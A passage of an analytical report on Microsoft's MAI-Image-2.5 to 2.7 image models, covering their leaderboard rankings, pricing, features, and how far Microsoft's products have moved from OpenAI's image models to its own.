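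The save rate is a better measure of usefulness than a leaderboard because it reflects what people did with their own pictures. If users previously saved 40 of every 100 edits, a 26% increase would bring that to about 50. But Microsoft didn't give the original rate or name the model it replaced. It also didn't say whether it compared the two models at the same time on similar users, so other changes to OneDrive could account for part of the increase.

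Suleyman has also cautiously expressed a wish for independence. He told Goldman and Kahn about a "self-sufficiency effort" that had been under way for about a year, while Microsoft also tried to extend its partnership with OpenAI. He called the result "a best-of-both environment". Microsoft wanted to be able to manage without OpenAI while keeping access to its models.

Commentators have emphasised the separation more. The Next Web said the July changes were about "money and independence", and Windows Central's *Microsoft’s Copilot leadership shake‑up signals a major shift* presented the March reorganisation as a change in how Microsoft plans its future in AI.

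Even for its image models, Microsoft relied on outside models to prepare some of the training data. GPT-4o and other outside models wrote captions for some of the training images. Microsoft AI said that it trained its models "without distillation from third-party models", meaning that they did not learn by imitating another company's model. Both statements can be true, because learning from another model's descriptions is different from copying its pictures.

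Bargaining power is a plausible motive, but Microsoft has not stated it. Microsoft will need new terms if it wants OpenAI's models after 2032, and a good alternative would let it refuse terms it doesn't like. The advantage is smaller before then, because Microsoft already has a licence and doesn't pay for the models it uses in its own products. Cost and control better explain what it did in 2026.

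### From MAI-Image-2.5 to MAI-Image-2.7

Microsoft announced four more image models between May and November 2026, along with faster "Flash" versions of three of them. It cited rankings from Arena for some and from Artificial Analysis for others. Each site ranks models separately for generating pictures from text and for editing existing pictures, so "number two" can refer to any of four lists.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Main additions | Rank on Arena | Rank on Artificial Analysis |
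|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | Announced 26 May, released 2 June | Editing of uploaded pictures | 3rd for text-to-image, 2nd for editing (2 June) | Not cited |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | 23 July | Finer detail and more precise edits | Not cited | 7th for text-to-image, 1st for editing (19 August) |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Announced 10 August, in Foundry by September | Several reference pictures, web information, higher resolution | 2nd for text-to-image, 2nd for editing (4 September) | 2nd for text-to-image, 1st for editing (4 September) |
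| MAI-Image-2.7 | Preview 27 October, released 17 November | Transparent backgrounds, more stable repeated edits | Not cited | 1st for editing (16 November) |

#### MAI-Image-2.5 and 2.5-Pro

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) lists text rendering, stylised illustration and commercial images as the main improvements over MAI-Image-2. Text rendering had been a relative weakness of the older model on Arena.

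In Arena's ranking of 5 June, MAI-Image-2.5 was behind at least three models, which scored 1385, 1273 and 1269. Either it had already fallen from third place, or that placing was among developers rather than models.

Microsoft AI made the larger change on 2 June, when it released the model with image editing. Users could now change one price on a poster without regenerating the whole picture. Microsoft AI said the model could also remove motion blur, add an object with suitable shadows, and keep a person recognisable when changing their pose or expression.

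It supported the editing claims with blind votes on Arena from 31 May and 1 June, divided into 12 types of edit. The chart left out comparisons in which voters rated both results as poor. That is reasonable for deciding which model is better, but it hides how often both failed, which matters to anyone who needs a usable edit.

MAI-Image-2.5-Pro followed on 23 July for work in which quality matters most, such as the main picture in an advertisement. Microsoft AI charged $106 per million image tokens, compared with $47 for the standard version. If both use as many tokens per picture as assumed earlier for MAI-Image-2, a picture costs about 11 cents with Pro and about 5 cents with the standard version. Microsoft's model card describes training as "ongoing" on the day of release, so the company began selling the model before finishing it.

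In August, Artificial Analysis ranked MAI-Image-2.5-Pro first for editing but only seventh for text-to-image, according to a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026). An editing model has to change one part of a picture and preserve the rest, so doing this well doesn't guarantee that it can create a good picture from scratch.

#### MAI-Image-2.6

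MAI-Image-2.6 gave Microsoft its highest text-to-image rank, second place on Arena. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain over version 2.5 of 79 points overall and 91 points for text rendering. An unsigned news summary, *Microsoft AI's MAI-Image-2.6 Debuts at #2*, gives its score as 1,336, which is 45 points behind GPT Image 2. These figures fit Arena's earlier ones, since a 79-point gain to 1,336 implies a score of 1,257 for version 2.5, close to its 1,253 in June.

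Under the formula behind Arena's scores, MAI-Image-2.6 should win 44% of comparisons with GPT Image 2, compared with about 24% for MAI-Image-2 in June. It should also beat MAI-Image-2 in 71% of comparisons, a larger improvement than MAI-Image-2 made over MAI-Image-1.

The rest of the ranking was changing just as fast. According to the same summary, version 2.5 had fallen to tenth less than three months after Microsoft announced it in third place.

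Artificial Analysis largely confirmed the result. On 25 August it ranked a preview of MAI-Image-2.6 first for editing and second for text-to-image, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026).

When the model reached Foundry, Microsoft AI said users could now combine a person from one picture with a product from another and the style of a third. The model could also search the web, which would help with a poster for a recent event or an infographic that needs current figures. The maximum resolution rose to "1.5K". If that means 1,536 pixels on each side, the largest picture has 2.25 times as many pixels as MAI-Image-2's.

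#### MAI-Image-2.7

Microsoft first released MAI-Image-2.7 on 27 October as a preview that could only edit pictures. *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the preview scored 1,193 on Artificial Analysis and ranked second for editing, behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. Suleyman was referring to that ranking when he announced that MAI-Image was the second-best image editing model in the world.

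The full release on 17 November could also generate pictures from text. *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场* (杨, 2026) described a new workspace called Canvas, where users start from a prompt or a sketch, select part of the result, and replace it, move it or change its style. Canvas runs on the Flash version. Both versions can produce pictures with transparent backgrounds, so a designer can place a logo or product on a page without cutting it out first.

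By then, MAI-Image-2.7 had risen to first place for editing on Artificial Analysis with 1,215 points, 4 more than OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst. If the scores work as they do on Arena, voters would choose Microsoft's edit in about 50.6% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.7* reports a clearer improvement over the company's previous model, version 2.6, with a gain of 65 points, equivalent to winning 59% of comparisons.

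The two companies' models differ much more in price than in quality. According to 杨, Microsoft charges about $35 per 1,000 pictures for MAI-Image-2.7 and about $10 for the Flash version, and says the full model costs about a fifth as much as OpenAI's. That implies about $175 per 1,000 pictures for OpenAI's model at its "max" setting. Microsoft noted that the comparison depends on the settings, the task and the method of evaluation, and a cheaper OpenAI setting would narrow the gap.

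MAI-Image-2.7 costs 3.5 cents a picture, about the same as the estimate for MAI-Image-2 seven months earlier, in April, and it can also edit pictures. This fits the aim Microsoft AI stated when it released version 2.7 with six other models, which was to offer good models at a price that lets businesses use them heavily.

### Which models do Microsoft's products use?

Microsoft has replaced OpenAI's image models as the default in some products, but customers can still use OpenAI's models in others. The table gives the latest evidence for each product. Most of it dates from May to August 2026, so Microsoft may since have switched some products to version 2.6 or 2.7.

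| Product | Microsoft's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | MAI-Image-2.5 by default since July | Possibly still optional |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5 for generation since June and editing since July | Available to choose in May |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5 by default for the main editing tasks | Not disclosed |
| Copilot for consumers | MAI-Image-2 and its efficient version began rolling out in spring | Current use unclear |
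| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Available in PowerPoint | Powered image features across the Office apps in May |

Bing has changed the most. Microsoft AI wrote in July that Bing Image Creator was "100% in-house by default", using MAI-Image-2.5 for both generation and editing. Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Announces New Model Variants, Minor Shift Away from OpenAI* named the Pro version instead, but Microsoft's announcement is the better source for which model Bing uses.

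The words "by default" do not rule out other models. In August, Microsoft's page for the tool still listed MAI-Image-2e, GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 as options. The page also contained instructions for MAI-Image-1, so Microsoft had probably not updated it since July. The page is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's models were still available, but it does suggest that the efficient version of MAI-Image-2 reached Bing before version 2.5 took over.

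In May, Microsoft's *PowerPoint* (2026), an entry in its list of planned and launched features, announced that PowerPoint users could pick an image model from OpenAI, Black Forest Labs or Microsoft. Office Watch's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* also reported that OpenAI's newer image model was available in PowerPoint with Copilot. Microsoft can therefore reduce its costs by changing the default while still letting customers select an OpenAI model, though it has not disclosed how many do.

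OpenAI's position was strongest in Microsoft 365 Copilot. HubSite 365's *Microsoft Copilot* reported in May that OpenAI's models powered image features in Copilot Chat, Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams. In July, Microsoft announced a switch in PowerPoint but not a general switch in the other apps. The announcement also didn't mention the consumer version of Copilot, one of the two products that Microsoft AI had promised in March would get MAI-Image-2.

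Thurrott called July's news a "minor shift" away from OpenAI, while 24/7 Wall St. treated the August ranking as "hard evidence" that Microsoft's plan to replace outside models was working. A high rank shows that Microsoft's model can compete, but whether Microsoft has replaced a supplier depends on which model its products use by default. By that measure, the shift was substantial in Bing, partial in PowerPoint and OneDrive, and unproven in Copilot.

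Microsoft could also reverse its move to in-house models. Microsoft AI says the company evaluates all models before choosing one for a product. Nadella wrote that Microsoft was starting to send traffic from its products to MAI models where they performed well enough, according to Shopifreaks' *Microsoft launches two in-house AI models* (2026). Microsoft already has the right to use future OpenAI models, so it could switch if one does a task better at an acceptable cost.
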